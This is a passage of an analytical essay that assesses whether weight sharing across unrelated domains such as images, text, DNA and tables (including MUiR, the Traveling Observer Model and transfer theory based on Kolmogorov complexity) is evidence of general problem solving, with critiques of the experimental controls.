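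A system could consist of ten thousand networks that share no weights, each trained on one task, and a program that sends every question to the right network. One network might label tomato leaves, another translate Welsh, and another predict where proteins bind to DNA. If the networks covered every known task, the system would do very well on any benchmark made up of those tasks. But for a new kind of problem, somebody would have to collect data and train another network. Chollet makes a similar criticism of benchmarks that simply add more tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, a longer list measures more skills but not the ability to acquire them.

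This collection scores zero in Chollet's formula on every task it covers, because the starting system already contains the solutions and so the generalisation difficulty is zero. It could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure if its tasks included enough simple environments and the program could recognise which one it was in. The same system can therefore score zero under one definition and well under the other, and sharing contributes to neither score.

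A module can also be used everywhere without being able to solve anything. All ten thousand networks multiply grids of weights by lists of numbers, and a single small routine could do this for all of them. Few modules could be more widely used or affect the results more, since every network would stop working without it, but the routine can't label a leaf or translate a word.

People wrote the routine, so sharing it is only methodological. But a learned module could be almost as weak as evidence of general problem solving. In one of Meyerson's systems, which recognised facial attributes such as smiles, the networks could mix in an "identity layer" that passes its input on unchanged. The networks almost always increased their use of this layer, and including it improved the results. If an ordinary layer learned to pass its input on nearly unchanged, it would be shared and useful, but it would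 not be a sign of general problem solving.

### How strong is sharing as evidence?

Sharing is evidence of general problem solving only if it is more common in general problem solvers than in narrow systems. Let G mean that a system is a general problem solver, N that it is narrow, and S that it uses the same learned module in very different domains. By Bayes' rule:

P(G | S) / P(N | S) = P(G) / P(N) × P(S | G) / P(S | N)

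The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, observing S does not change the odds. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of being a general problem solver before any observation, which is odds of 1 to 99. The table shows how different observations would change that chance. All the figures are invented.

| Observation | How often in general solvers | How often in narrow systems | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
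|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training method in every domain | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Same learned module in several domains | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Same, and a random module works worse in all of them | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Learns a new kind of problem from few examples, with no redesign | 90% | 3% | 30 | 23% |

The ratios in the table can't simply be multiplied, because the observations overlap. A system in the third row is also in the second.

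The figure for narrow systems matters most. If Meyerson's first premise is right and every general problem solver shares learned modules across domains, P(S | G) is 1. But if 60 percent of narrow systems share them too, the ratio is only about 1.7. Finding shared modules would then be only weak evidence of general problem solving, though finding none would rule it out. If general problem solvers had enough capacity to keep their domains separate, so that only 40 percent shared modules, the ratio would be about 0.67 and sharing would be slight evidence against general problem solving.

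Sometimes designers build the sharing into a network. Kaiser and colleagues gave the MultiModel a large shared body, so its eight tasks had to use the same weights whether or not it could solve new problems well. The sharing alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. Any evidence has to come from what the shared weights do, such as improving results in a second domain more than weights trained on shuffled data do.

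Researchers can estimate how often narrow systems share modules by training many of them and checking. This is harder for general problem solvers because there is no agreed set of them to examine. People are the clearest example, but nobody can swap modules in and out of a brain. Large language models are another candidate, though it is a separate question whether their wide range of abilities comes from shared modules or from something closer to many specialized modules in one network.

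## Sharing weights between image, text and DNA models

Modular universal reparameterization (MUiR) is Meyerson and Miikkulainen's method for sharing learned weights between their image, text and DNA networks. It cuts the networks into small blocks, then searches for blocks that can share a learned part, whichever network they belong to.

### Cutting the networks into blocks

Most of a network's weights are in grids that turn one list of numbers into another. MUiR cuts each grid into blocks of 16 × 16 weights, each turning 16 inputs into 16 outputs, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs gives 256 blocks. A convolutional layer has a separate grid for each position its pattern covers. The DNA network's pattern covers 24 neighbouring positions, which makes 24 × 256 = 6,144 blocks, and a fully connected layer adds another 256. The text network has 4,096 blocks and the larger of two image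 networks has 2,268, for a total of 12,764 across the three.

Meyerson calls each block's place in its network a pseudo-task. The pseudo-tasks in a DNA network and an image network may be unrelated, but each requires a function that turns 16 numbers into 16 numbers. A function that solves one can therefore be used in any of the others, though it may work badly there.

Each network has its own first and last layers. The first converts pixels, words or DNA letters into internal numbers, and the last converts internal numbers into predictions. Meyerson's dissertation explains why these layers need to be separate. If two tasks differed only in the order of their inputs, a part that worked for one would fail on the other unless an earlier layer had learned to put the inputs into a common order.

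### Generating blocks from hypermodules

Forcing two blocks to use the same 256 weights would be very restrictive. Meyerson and Miikkulainen took a looser form of sharing from Ha, Dai and Le's *HyperNetworks* (2016), in which a small network, the hypernetwork, produces the weights of a larger one from a short list of numbers. In a test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 weights produced a layer of 12,544 weights from a list of four numbers. The resulting network was 99.24 percent accurate, compared with 99.28 percent for an ordinary network.

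MUiR uses thousands of small generators called hypermodules. Each one consists of four 16 × 16 grids, H₁ to H₄, and each block has its own context vector of four numbers, z₁ to z₄. The weights of the block are then:

B = z₁H₁ + z₂H₂ + z₃H₃ + z₄H₄

Gradient descent adjusts both the grids and the context vectors. If a block in the text network and a block in the DNA network use the same hypermodule, training on text changes the grids, which also changes the DNA network. The two blocks can still have very different weights, because one context vector might use mostly H₁ and the other a mixture of H₂ and H₄.

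This flexibility makes some of the sharing nominal. When four or fewer blocks use a hypermodule, each could take one grid for itself, and their weights could be as different as in ordinary networks. The blocks must have something in common only when five or more use the same hypermodule. Meyerson and Miikkulainen call hypermodules used by more than four blocks generic and all others specific, because a hypermodule saves weights only when more than four blocks use it.

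The formula for the blocks' initial weights may also contain a mistake. Meyerson and Miikkulainen wanted these weights to be as large as in an ordinary network, but their formula treats the sum of four independent random numbers as four times a single one, which overestimates the sum's spread by a factor of two. If their code follows the formula, the initial weights are half as large as intended. Because the size of initial weights can affect learning, this could account for some of the difference between MUiR and ordinary training. It wouldn't explain a difference between MUiR with and without other domains, because both initialize the weights in the same way.

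### Searching for blocks that can share

At first, every block has a hypermodule of its own and the networks share nothing. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose half of the blocks at random.
2. Give each of them a second candidate, drawn from the hypermodules in use. One that serves ten blocks is ten times as likely to come up as one that serves a single block. Very occasionally, the candidate is a new hypermodule.
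3. Train all the networks together for 1,000 steps, with each chosen block a blend of its two candidates.
4. Keep whichever candidate has the larger share of the blend.

If B₀ and B₁ are the weights that the two candidates produce, the blend is:

B = p₀B₀ + p₁B₁, where p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁)) and p₀ = 1 − p₁

This formula, called a softmax, turns the scores s₀ and s₁ into shares that add up to 1. The shares start out equal, and gradient descent changes the scores along with the weights. A hypermodule disappears once no block uses it. After the last round, the program returns to the version that did best on held-out data and trains it further without changing which blocks share hypermodules.

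The blend gives the search separate feedback on every block. If the search could only test complete sharing patterns, each test would return at most one score per network to guide thousands of decisions. Meyerson and Miikkulainen show how much testing this can save in an idealised case, where the same hypermodule is right for every block and the score always identifies it. If a fraction w of the blocks have the wrong hypermodule, a random draw gives each of them another wrong one with probability w, so a fraction w² are still wrong after the round. With 12,764 blocks and only one right at the start, the expected number of wrong blocks falls below one after 17 rounds.

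Real networks don't meet these conditions. There may be no single hypermodule that suits every block, and the best choice for one block can change as the others train. The scores also come from the training examples, so a candidate can be chosen because it helps the network memorise them.

### A test with a known answer

Meyerson and Miikkulainen first tried the search on 30 artificial tasks. In each task, the network has to predict a weighted sum of 20 inputs. The tasks form three groups of ten, and within a group the correct weights differ only by a constant factor. Each task has 15 examples, but the researchers held back five. The remaining ten are too few to determine 20 weights, so solving a task reliably requires using the others in its group.

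In this test, each hypermodule was a list of 20 weights and each context vector was a single number. The search began with 30 hypermodules and would ideally end with three. On examples without noise, it found the three true groups by generation 59 and then kept them.

One control chose between candidates at random, and the other, the oracle, used the true groups from the start. The table gives the average test error over ten runs.

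| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Random sharing | 1.26 | 4.67 |
| True groups (oracle) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| MUiR | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The oracle's 0.77 came from occasional overfitting to one of the tasks, and its median error was zero. Random sharing was hardly better than no sharing, and much worse with noise, so the improvement depended on finding the right groups. On the noisy version, earlier multitask methods had errors between 0.35 and 0.48, so MUiR was competitive but not the best.

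These tasks suit MUiR because a hypermodule with a one-number context can express exactly the kind of similarity found within each group. Each task was also closely related to nine others. Testing 30 unrelated tasks would have shown whether the search keeps blocks separate when they have nothing to share, which may well be the case for photographs and DNA.

### The image, text and DNA results

The image task was CIFAR-10. The text task was to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles totaling about two million words. The DNA task was to predict how strongly a CRISPR gene-editing complex binds to places in the genome that it isn't supposed to cut, using data on about 30 million positions.

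Meyerson's dissertation describes an earlier trial with much smaller networks, which had between 26 and 49 blocks. On handwritten digits, MUiR alone raised the error from 0.77 to 1.13 percent, and training with the other two domains brought it back down to 0.91. On film reviews, MUiR alone lowered the error from 14.34 to 13.90 percent, but training with the other domains raised it to 14.15. The DNA errors were 0.1549 for ordinary training, 0.1557 for MUiR alone and 0.1545 for all three domains. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

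In the larger experiment, the text network was an LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a memory of what came before. The DNA network was a wide version of DeepBind, a convolutional network for predicting where proteins bind. The image network in each joint run was either the 40-layer WideResNet or the older, five-layer LeNet. The last column shows how much of the total improvement came from adding the other two domains. Lower scores are better.

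| Network | Trained with | Ordinary training | MUiR alone | MUiR, three domains | Cross-domain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (perplexity) | WideResNet, DNA | 134.41 | 132.06 | 128.10 | 63% |
| LSTM (perplexity) | LeNet, DNA | 134.41 | 132.06 | 130.77 | 35% |
| DeepBind (squared error) | WideResNet, text | 0.1540 | 0.1466 | 0.1464 | 3% |
| DeepBind (squared error) | LeNet, text | 0.1540 | 0.1466 | 0.1464 | 3% |
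| LeNet (% wrong) | text, DNA | 21.08 | 20.67 | 20.23 | 52% |
| WideResNet (% wrong) | text, DNA | 8.48 | 8.50 | 9.02 | none (it got worse) |

In the first row, text perplexity fell by 6.31 points, of which 2.35 came from the method and 3.96 from the other domains. For DNA, nearly all of the improvement came from the method. Splitting the DNA network into blocks that share weights with each other lowered its error by 0.0074, and adding images and text lowered it by only another 0.0002.

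Meyerson and Miikkulainen report that MUiR beat ordinary training in all 16 runs with the LSTM, DeepBind and LeNet, including those with a single domain. They also report 16 results for networks trained with one or two other domains, but only nine of these were better than the same network's result with MUiR on a single domain. When text and DNA were trained together, both results were slightly worse than with single-domain MUiR, at 132.62 for text and 0.1469 for DNA. LeNet had its best result, 19.59 percent, when trained with DNA alone, but with text alone it reached 21.02 percent, worse than its 20.67 percent with single-domain MUiR.

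Several of these differences may be noise, because Meyerson and Miikkulainen ran most of the setups only once. They added 20 runs each for ordinary training of LeNet, the LSTM and DeepBind, and 20 for the three trained jointly. Joint training was better for all three networks (p < 0.0001). These extra runs test the total gain, but splitting that gain into its parts also requires the results for MUiR alone, which come from single runs.

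The standard errors from the repeated runs imply that the perplexity of an ordinary LSTM had a standard deviation of about 2.8 between runs, compared with only about 0.5 for three-domain MUiR. If MUiR alone is as stable as three-domain MUiR, the 3.96-point cross-domain gain for text is much too large to be chance, but if MUiR alone varies as much as ordinary training, chance differences between two runs could plausibly produce a gain of that size. The DNA gain of 0.0002 is smaller than the run-to-run variation on either assumption, so the experiment gives no good evidence that images or text helped with DNA.

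### Why the stronger image network got worse

WideResNet was less accurate whenever it shared weights with other models. Its error was 8.50 percent when MUiR was applied to it alone, compared with 8.69 percent when it shared weights with the text model, 9.20 with the DNA model and 9.02 with both.

Ha and colleagues had earlier used one hypernetwork to generate the weights for all the layers of the same WideResNet, and its error rose from 6.73 to 8.02 percent. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) describes lower accuracy and slower convergence as weaknesses of that design. But when MUiR generated the weights for WideResNet alone, the error hardly changed, perhaps because every block could start with its own hypermodule. WideResNet did worse only when other domains were added, so this looks like negative transfer, though the results come from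 single runs.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen ran LeNet to test whether images were the problem. LeNet improved, so they concluded that the cause was WideResNet's architecture, whose many layers are highly specialised to work together. Meyerson's dissertation suggests another reason, which is that this WideResNet is the smallest of the high-performing ones and so may have few weights to spare for compromises with text and DNA.

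A less favourable reading of the comparison is that learning from unrelated domains may help networks that are far from the best possible performance and hinder those that are close to it. LeNet gets about one picture in five wrong, and even its best result with MUiR has more than twice the error of an ordinary WideResNet. But the two networks differ in depth and design as well as accuracy, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

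### The missing control

Even if sharing weights across domains reliably improved the text network, we would not know what it had gained from the other networks. An experimenter could test this with Caruana's control by training the LSTM with a WideResNet whose image labels had been shuffled. If perplexity still fell to about 128, knowledge about images could not be the reason. The same control for a DNA model would shuffle the binding strengths among the sequences.

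MUiR needs this control more than most methods because adding a partner network changes the search. Each new network adds thousands of hypermodules as candidates for places in the text network. Meyerson and Miikkulainen suggest that WideResNet helped the others by adding "useful diversity" to the search. Diverse hypermodules might be useful even if they came from a network that had learned nothing sensible about images. Constantly swapping candidates also disturbs training, which could make memorisation harder, as noise often does.

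The image, text and DNA experiment also had no control that chose between candidates at random. In the artificial tasks, that control had shown that the grouping mattered. Many other pairings might also have worked in these networks.

### Which blocks shared

Most of the sharing involved the DNA network. In a run with WideResNet, the number of hypermodules used only by the DNA network fell almost to zero, and few were shared by just the image and text networks. In a layer-by-layer analysis of a run with LeNet, Meyerson and Miikkulainen found that most of the sharing above chance level also involved the DNA network. They note that it uses convolution, like the image network, and takes one-dimensional input, like the text network.

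Yet the DNA network gained almost nothing from sharing with the other domains, at least in test error, so the amount of sharing is a poor guide to how much it helps. The pattern of sharing suggests that the networks' architectures influenced which blocks shared weights. It might have been much the same if the same architectures had been trained on other data.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen also compared generic and specific hypermodules in one run with all three domains. By the end, 5,010 of the original 12,764 hypermodules remained. The 666 generic ones served 4,363 blocks, and the 4,344 specific ones served the other 8,401, or about two blocks each. About two-thirds of the blocks used hypermodules that could, in principle, have given each block a separate grid. These blocks may still have influenced each other, because training one changes the grids that the other uses, but their weights did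 not have to be similar.

The generic hypermodules and the blocks they produced had weights that were smaller on average and fell in a narrower range. Meyerson and Miikkulainen take this as a sign of generality, since a part that has to work in many places must do so with "minimal disruption" to each network. For the blocks, the difference in overall size had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵³, so it is very unlikely to be chance in this run, but the p-value doesn't show that the difference is large or that it would recur in other runs.

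We would also expect small weights in parts that do very little. If a network barely needs some of its connections, almost any hypermodule with small weights can fill those places, and it will spread without solving anything. The weights might also be small because the blocks that share a hypermodule pull its grids in different directions, so the changes partly cancel out. To test whether the generic blocks are useful or merely harmless, one could set them all to zero, measure how much each network's error rises, and compare that with the rise from zeroing an equal number of specific blocks.

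The same doubt applies to the "supermodule" in Meyerson's dissertation, a single hypermodule that spread during one run until a large fraction of the blocks in the three networks used it. Each of these blocks then needed only four numbers of its own instead of 256. Meyerson took this as a hint of surprisingly regular structure across the pseudo-tasks, but also asked whether the supermodule was a superior species or "the epidemic spread of a destructive virus".

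The search rule favours such growth, because the more blocks a hypermodule serves, the more often the program tries it in others. Popularity probably doesn't explain everything, since the hypermodule must still outperform the alternative in each block, but one that does no harm could do so often enough to spread. The supermodule may also not be a regular outcome. In the run with 666 generic hypermodules, each served at least five blocks, so the most popular one can have served no more than 1,038 blocks, or 8 percent of the total.

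### The reviewers' objections

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper after some debate about its experiments. One reviewer objected that a perplexity of 128 was far from competitive (NeurIPS, 2019, published reviews). Reasonably well-tuned models from 2017 reached about 65 on the same text, and the best result at the time was about 39. The reviewer noticed a smaller gap on CIFAR-10, where Meyerson and Miikkulainen's ordinary WideResNet had an error of 8.48 percent, compared with 6.73 percent for Ha and colleagues' version. This reviewer also asked for tests of which parts of MUiR mattered most and, like another reviewer, wanted a comparison with other multitask methods on the three domains.

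A weak baseline is easier to improve, so a six-point gain at a perplexity of 134 could come from a general benefit, such as less memorisation, that a well-tuned network already gets from its training settings.

In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Meyerson and Miikkulainen compared MUiR with two rival methods. One gives matching blocks identical weights. The other, parallel adapters, adds a small correction to the shared weights for each block. Both require choosing the matching blocks beforehand, so the researchers matched them by position across the networks, first with first, second with second, and so on. They also tried starting MUiR from these matches.

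| Method | Text (perplexity) | DNA (squared error) | LeNet (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 135.03 | 0.1543 | 21.46 |
| Exactly equal weights | 145.88 | 0.1519 | 21.09 |
| Parallel adapters | 132.02 | 0.1600 | 21.05 |
| MUiR | 130.70 | 0.1464 | 20.51 |
| MUiR, starting from the pairs | 128.94 | 0.1465 | 20.72 |

MUiR beat both rivals on all three tasks, which answers the objection that it might be no better than existing methods. The comparison is weaker evidence about learning across domains. On DNA, for example, MUiR had already reached 0.1466 in the main experiment without any partners. Starting from the arbitrary pairs also worked about as well as starting with no sharing, and better on text. The search may have replaced the bad pairs, or it may not matter much which blocks share.

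To answer the complaint about weak baselines, Meyerson and Miikkulainen trained AWD-LSTM, a heavily tuned text network, together with LeNet. During training, MUiR reduced the number of weights in AWD-LSTM's LSTM layers from 19.8 million to 8.8 million, and the network reached a perplexity of 71.01. An ordinary AWD-LSTM with the same reduced number of weights in those layers reached 73.64, and the full-sized version reached 69.94.

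MUiR was 2.63 points better than a smaller network with the same final number of weights, but 1.07 points worse than the full-size network it started from. It therefore looks like a fairly good way to compress a network, though it had an advantage over the smaller one because it began training at full size. The reply gives no result for MUiR applied to AWD-LSTM alone, so we can't tell whether LeNet contributed anything. In fairness, the researchers kept training settings that suited AWD-LSTM and did not tune MUiR for it.

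They declined to compare MUiR with the MultiModel, which uses one new architecture for every task, saying that the MultiModel addresses a different question. The first reviewer raised the paper's score after the reply. NeurIPS recommended acceptance, calling the idea novel and effective, and asked for the promised extra results in the final version.

### Later experiments

Meyerson and Miikkulainen later designed the traveling observer model, which places the inputs and outputs of many tasks in one learned space. Other researchers have often had less need for MUiR's search, because transformers can process very different data once another layer has turned them into lists of tokens. When the networks for two domains have identical layers, the obvious choice is to share each layer with its counterpart. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026), for example, adds 15,625 tokens for short stretches of DNA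 to a language model with over 150,000 text tokens, and uses the same weights to process them all. The model learns to answer written questions about DNA sequences, so its tasks connect the two kinds of data, which MUiR's did not.

*High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (2022) describes one set of weights for many kinds of data and tasks. Using separate weights made performance worse, and sharing cut the number of weights to a sixth. But some of the data were similarly connected, as different recordings of the same moments in a video, so parts of the network that track timing in one recording should also work for the others. *A Shared Encoder Approach to Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) also uses matched data, pairing medical images with their descriptions. Its shared network has as many weights as the two separate networks together, which rules out size as an explanation for any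 difference. Adding some early layers for each kind of data consistently improved the shared network, and MUiR also leaves its first layers unshared.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to MUiR, because its method needs no matched pairs. Image networks that shared weights with text or audio did better than networks trained on images alone, especially when there were few examples or the categories were hard to tell apart. The same method was tested with and without the other data, so the difference measures a cross-domain gain. However, the text covers the same subjects as the images and can teach a network about them. *Multimodal Pathway* (2024) deliberately uses irrelevant data. It merges weights from a transformer trained on, say, audio into one for images, and reports consistent improvements for images, video, audio and three-dimensional scans. Here, too, shuffling the borrowed weights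 would help show how much of the improvement depends on what the other transformer had learned.

*IVT-Guard* (2026) trains a single model to detect AI-generated images, videos and text. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text was 88.33 percent after training on text alone and 96.96 percent after training on text and images. Adding text to the image training raised accuracy on unfamiliar images only from 91.13 to 92.13 percent. Text gained more from images than images did from text, as with MUiR. The gain for text is far clearer than anything in the 2019 experiment, but the model's task was the same in every medium, whereas MUiR's networks had to classify pictures, predict words and estimate how strongly a protein binds to DNA.

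## Why unrelated problems might have structure in common

Weights learned from photographs can help with DNA only if the two kinds of problem have something in common. The no free lunch theorem seems to imply that problems in general have nothing in common, and that no learner can be good at all of them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the agronomist has labelled all but three leaves. Each of the three is healthy or diseased, so their labels have eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally likely whatever the other leaves looked like, any set of guesses gets 1.5 right on average. A well-trained network then does no better than a coin toss or a rule that always answers "diseased".

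David Wolpert proved the general version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. It says that, averaged over all possible problems with two labels, every learner gets 50 percent of unseen examples right. A later version, which doesn't use averaging, says that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. People often cite these theorems as a reason to design a special tool for each kind of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is a mistake.

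Wolpert's theorem is correct, but its average includes worlds in which past examples provide no information about new ones. In such a world, even if 500 spotted leaves had all been diseased, the next spotted leaf would be as likely to be healthy as diseased. The theorem does not determine which problems occur in the actual world.

Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, makes the difference precise. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly don't, and the best program is more or less a copy of the list. If x is a random string of n bits, then:

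P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

At most one string in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. The no-free-lunch average is therefore almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn.

### Transfer between any two tasks

*Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Mahmud and Ray, 2008) uses the same measure to define how closely two tasks are related. Let h be a program that solves a new task, and h′ a program that solves an old one. K(h | h′) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h given h′ as input. If h and h′ contain the same component, this program can be shorter because it can copy the component from h′ instead of spelling it out.

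Their ideal learner gives each candidate solution a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K(h | h′)) and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as examples arrive. If h is the true solution, the learner's expected squared prediction errors sum to at most K(h | h′) × ln 2 over any number of examples. Without the old task, the limit is K(h) × ln 2. Because a program can ignore its input, K(h | h′) exceeds K(h) by at most a small constant. The old task therefore can't raise the limit by more than a small constant, even if the two tasks are unrelated.

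Mahmud and Ray conclude that transfer from one task to the next is "always justified", contrary to the common belief that unrelated tasks do harm. *On universal transfer learning* (Mahmud, 2009) develops the theory at greater length. The theory concerns an ideal learner, which can ignore whatever is useless in the old task. Networks that have to share weights often can't do this, so the cases of negative transfer in real networks don't contradict the theory.

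The result also only limits how much harm an old task can do. It doesn't guarantee any benefit, and the constants may be larger than whatever benefit there is. If, to use invented numbers, K(h) is 300 bits and K(h | h′) is 280, the limit on the total error falls from 208 to 194. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language can change them by an unknown constant. A constant of 50 bits would outweigh the 20 bits saved. With a constant of 5,000 bits, the limit would be about 3,500, which is too high to be useful to an agronomist with 500 leaves.

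K(h | h′) is uncomputable, like K itself, and more recent definitions have the same problem. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on it. Access to a trained model never makes that program longer, but the measure is still uncomputable and defined only up to a constant. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) develops a broader theory of distance between tasks that includes the Kolmogorov version as a special case.

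In their experiments, Mahmud and Ray used decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. They approximated K(h | h′) with something a computer can count, the number of nodes in the new tree minus the number that overlap with the old one. Each old tree was built from 80 percent of one database, and the learner had only 20 percent of another for the new task. The table gives the test error in percent, with the source of the old tree in brackets.

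| New task | No transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* proteins | 20.6 | 11.3 (yeast proteins), 10.2 (German credit), 9.7 (breast cancer) |
| Australian credit | 23.2 | 15.5 (German credit), 15.4 (*E. coli*), 15.2 (hepatitis) |
| Mushrooms | 13.8 | 4.6 (*E. coli*), 4.6 (breast cancer), 3.9 (German credit) |
| Breast cancer | 10.3 | 8.3 (heart disease), 8.1 (Australian credit), 7.8 (*E. coli*) |

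All twelve transfers helped, some of them a lot, but the source hardly mattered. German credit records helped with *E. coli* proteins as much as yeast proteins did, which would be surprising if the trees carried over knowledge about their subjects. The transfer may have provided only a rough guide to the size and shape of the new tree, since the overlap formula counts nodes in matching positions without comparing the tests at those nodes. A random tree of the same size would have been a good control, but Mahmud and Ray don't report trying one.

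### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real problems differ from patternless ones by measuring how far a trained network can compress a dataset's labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a standard code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. The network must also be stored, so its size counts toward the total. For example, 10,000 labels from two equally common classes need 10,000 bits if stored directly. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 1,520 bits. If the network itself can be compressed to 3,000 bits, the total is about 4,520 bits, which is less than 10,000, so the labels have a pattern.

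The researchers did this for a range of tables and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the label sets shrank to well below the size they take up when encoded directly, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

They then looked for a matching preference in the networks. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, so the networks lost the main advantage they have on photographs, but they still predicted well. A mathematical upper bound on the networks' error, based on how far they could be compressed after training, was close to their actual test error. Goldblum and colleagues therefore attribute nearly all of the networks' success on these tables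 to a preference for simple solutions.

Even untrained networks have this tendency. With random weights, GPT-2, an early language model, produces repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than chance. Training on text strengthens the tendency.

This is good evidence for methodological sharing. If real problems tend to be simple and common architectures favour simple solutions even before training, the same architecture can work on photographs, tables and text. It doesn't follow that weights learned from one will help with another. In Mahmud and Ray's terms, an old task can shorten the description of a new solution h by at most about K(h), its full length, so there isn't much to save if the new problem is very simple by itself.

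How simple a problem is also depends on the system solving it. Checking whether the number of ones among eight bits is odd takes one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low. The company Neuralk-AI tested recent networks for tables on this problem in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), and only three solved it. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms.

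### Do people choose problems that suit their tools?

Somebody thought each of these datasets was worth collecting and publishing for prediction. If no method could predict the labels, the data would be unlikely to become a benchmark. Some of the simplicity that real problems share may therefore come from how people choose them.

*Beyond IID* (2026) examined 1,128 datasets for a new benchmark, BeyondArena, and kept 142. One criterion was that models for tables had to be a suitable and competitive choice for the problem, though most of the rejected datasets failed for other reasons, such as being duplicates or not representing a real application. Selection also happens much earlier, when people decide what to record. A doctor who records blood pressure to predict heart disease already suspects that the two are related.

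Selection can't be the whole explanation. In a world like the one in Wolpert's theorem, people would find hardly any problems that suited their tools, however long they searched. They have found thousands, in fields such as medicine, geology and engineering. But because people selected these problems, we don't know how far the shared structure extends beyond them, and general problem solving partly means solving problems that nobody has picked yet. One could test how far it extends by taking columns at random from records kept for other purposes, such as a weather station's logs, and checking how often a network can predict one column from the rest.

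### Tables with no columns in common

The theory concerns ideal learners, and Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset. In *The Traveling Observer Model*, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2020) tried to train one network on many tables with unrelated columns. Unlike MUiR, their model shares even its first and last layers across tables.

The difficulty is that one table might list the acidity of wines and another the votes of politicians. There is no obvious way to line up their columns. Meyerson and Miikkulainen give every variable a location, which is a list of numbers z, and let training decide where it should be. A single function then predicts any variable from any others:

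ŷⱼ = g(Σᵢ f(xᵢ, zᵢ), zⱼ)

The network f turns each measured value xᵢ and its location into a list of 128 numbers. The model adds up these lists, so it can take any number of variables in any order. A second network, g, predicts a variable from this sum and the variable's location. Two tasks use the same f and g and differ only in the locations of their variables.

As a first check, the researchers treated each of the 1,024 pixels in small grey pictures as a separate variable, without giving the model their locations. The locations it learned started almost on top of each other and spread out during training into nearly the true grid. The prediction loss was 0.591 with learned locations, compared with 0.590 for the true grid and 0.660 for fixed random locations.

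Another test used 90 artificial tasks with a common structure built in. Each task placed its classes on concentric spheres, but the tasks had different numbers of features and classes, and each gave only five training examples per class. The model was 92.9 percent accurate after training on all the tasks together and 64.5 percent accurate after training on each alone. So the model can find a pattern shared by tables that have no columns in common.

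The main experiment used UCI-121, a set of 121 real classification tasks from fields such as botany, medicine and politics. The smallest has 10 examples and the largest 130,064.

| Network | Training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveling observer | each task alone | 68.18 |
| Plainer network | each task alone | 76.48 |
| Plainer network | all tasks, with separate first and last layers | 78.40 |
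| Soft layer ordering, an earlier sharing method | all tasks, with separate first and last layers | 80.31 |
| Best outside network | each task alone, tuned for each | 81.39 |
| Traveling observer | all tasks | 81.53 |

Joint training gained 13.35 points over the same model trained on one task at a time, 5.05 over the plainer network and 0.14 over the best outside network. If the plainer network counts as the ordinary method, the method gain is −8.30 points and the cross-domain gain is 13.35. This is the reverse of MUiR's result on DNA, where the method accounted for nearly all of the gain.

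But the cross-domain gain is large mainly because the model did very badly on small tables when it trained on them alone. On one audiology task it got nothing right, while the plainer network got 36 percent and the joint model 68. On a task of recognising plants by leaf texture, it got 4 percent alone, the plainer network 74 and the joint model 77. With 30 blocks of layers, the model was probably too big to learn from so few examples, and almost any additional data might have helped it. On several of the larger tables, joint training made it worse. Its accuracy on recognising letters fell from 97.5 percent alone to 94.8 percent jointly, even though the researchers fine-tuned the joint model separately on each task with more than 5,000 examples.

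The joint model's lead of 0.14 points over the best outside network is too small to mean much. Mean accuracy varied by more than that with the length of the location lists, rising to 81.97 when the lists were cut from 128 numbers to 64 and falling to 80.68 when they were lengthened to 256. Still, the joint model used one set of training settings for every task and matched outside networks that other researchers had tuned to each task. It also performed best outright on 29 percent of the tasks, compared with 13 percent for the best outside network.

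Meyerson and Miikkulainen suggest that seemingly unrelated tasks may come from similar underlying processes. The learned locations support this only modestly. They fall into three groups: input variables, common classes and uncommon classes. The researchers interpret the last two as a general notion of normal and abnormal. However, any table with labels, whatever its subject, has some classes more common than others. The model may have learned useful ways of making predictions, and little that links wine to politics. As with MUiR, training with shuffled labels in the other tables would help test this.

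### Learning to predict from artificial tables

A new table is still a problem for the traveling observer, because training has to find a location for each new column. Meyerson and Miikkulainen noticed that if whole examples took the place of variables in their formula, the result would be a function that reads a dataset and returns a predictor. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, does roughly that. Its training data contain no real tables at all. To make an artificial one, a program goes through these steps:

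1. Draw a random graph of variables connected by arrows, with no loops.
2. Give the variables at the start random values, and calculate each of the others from the ones that point to it, using a randomly chosen function and some noise.
3. Choose some of the variables as columns and one as the target.
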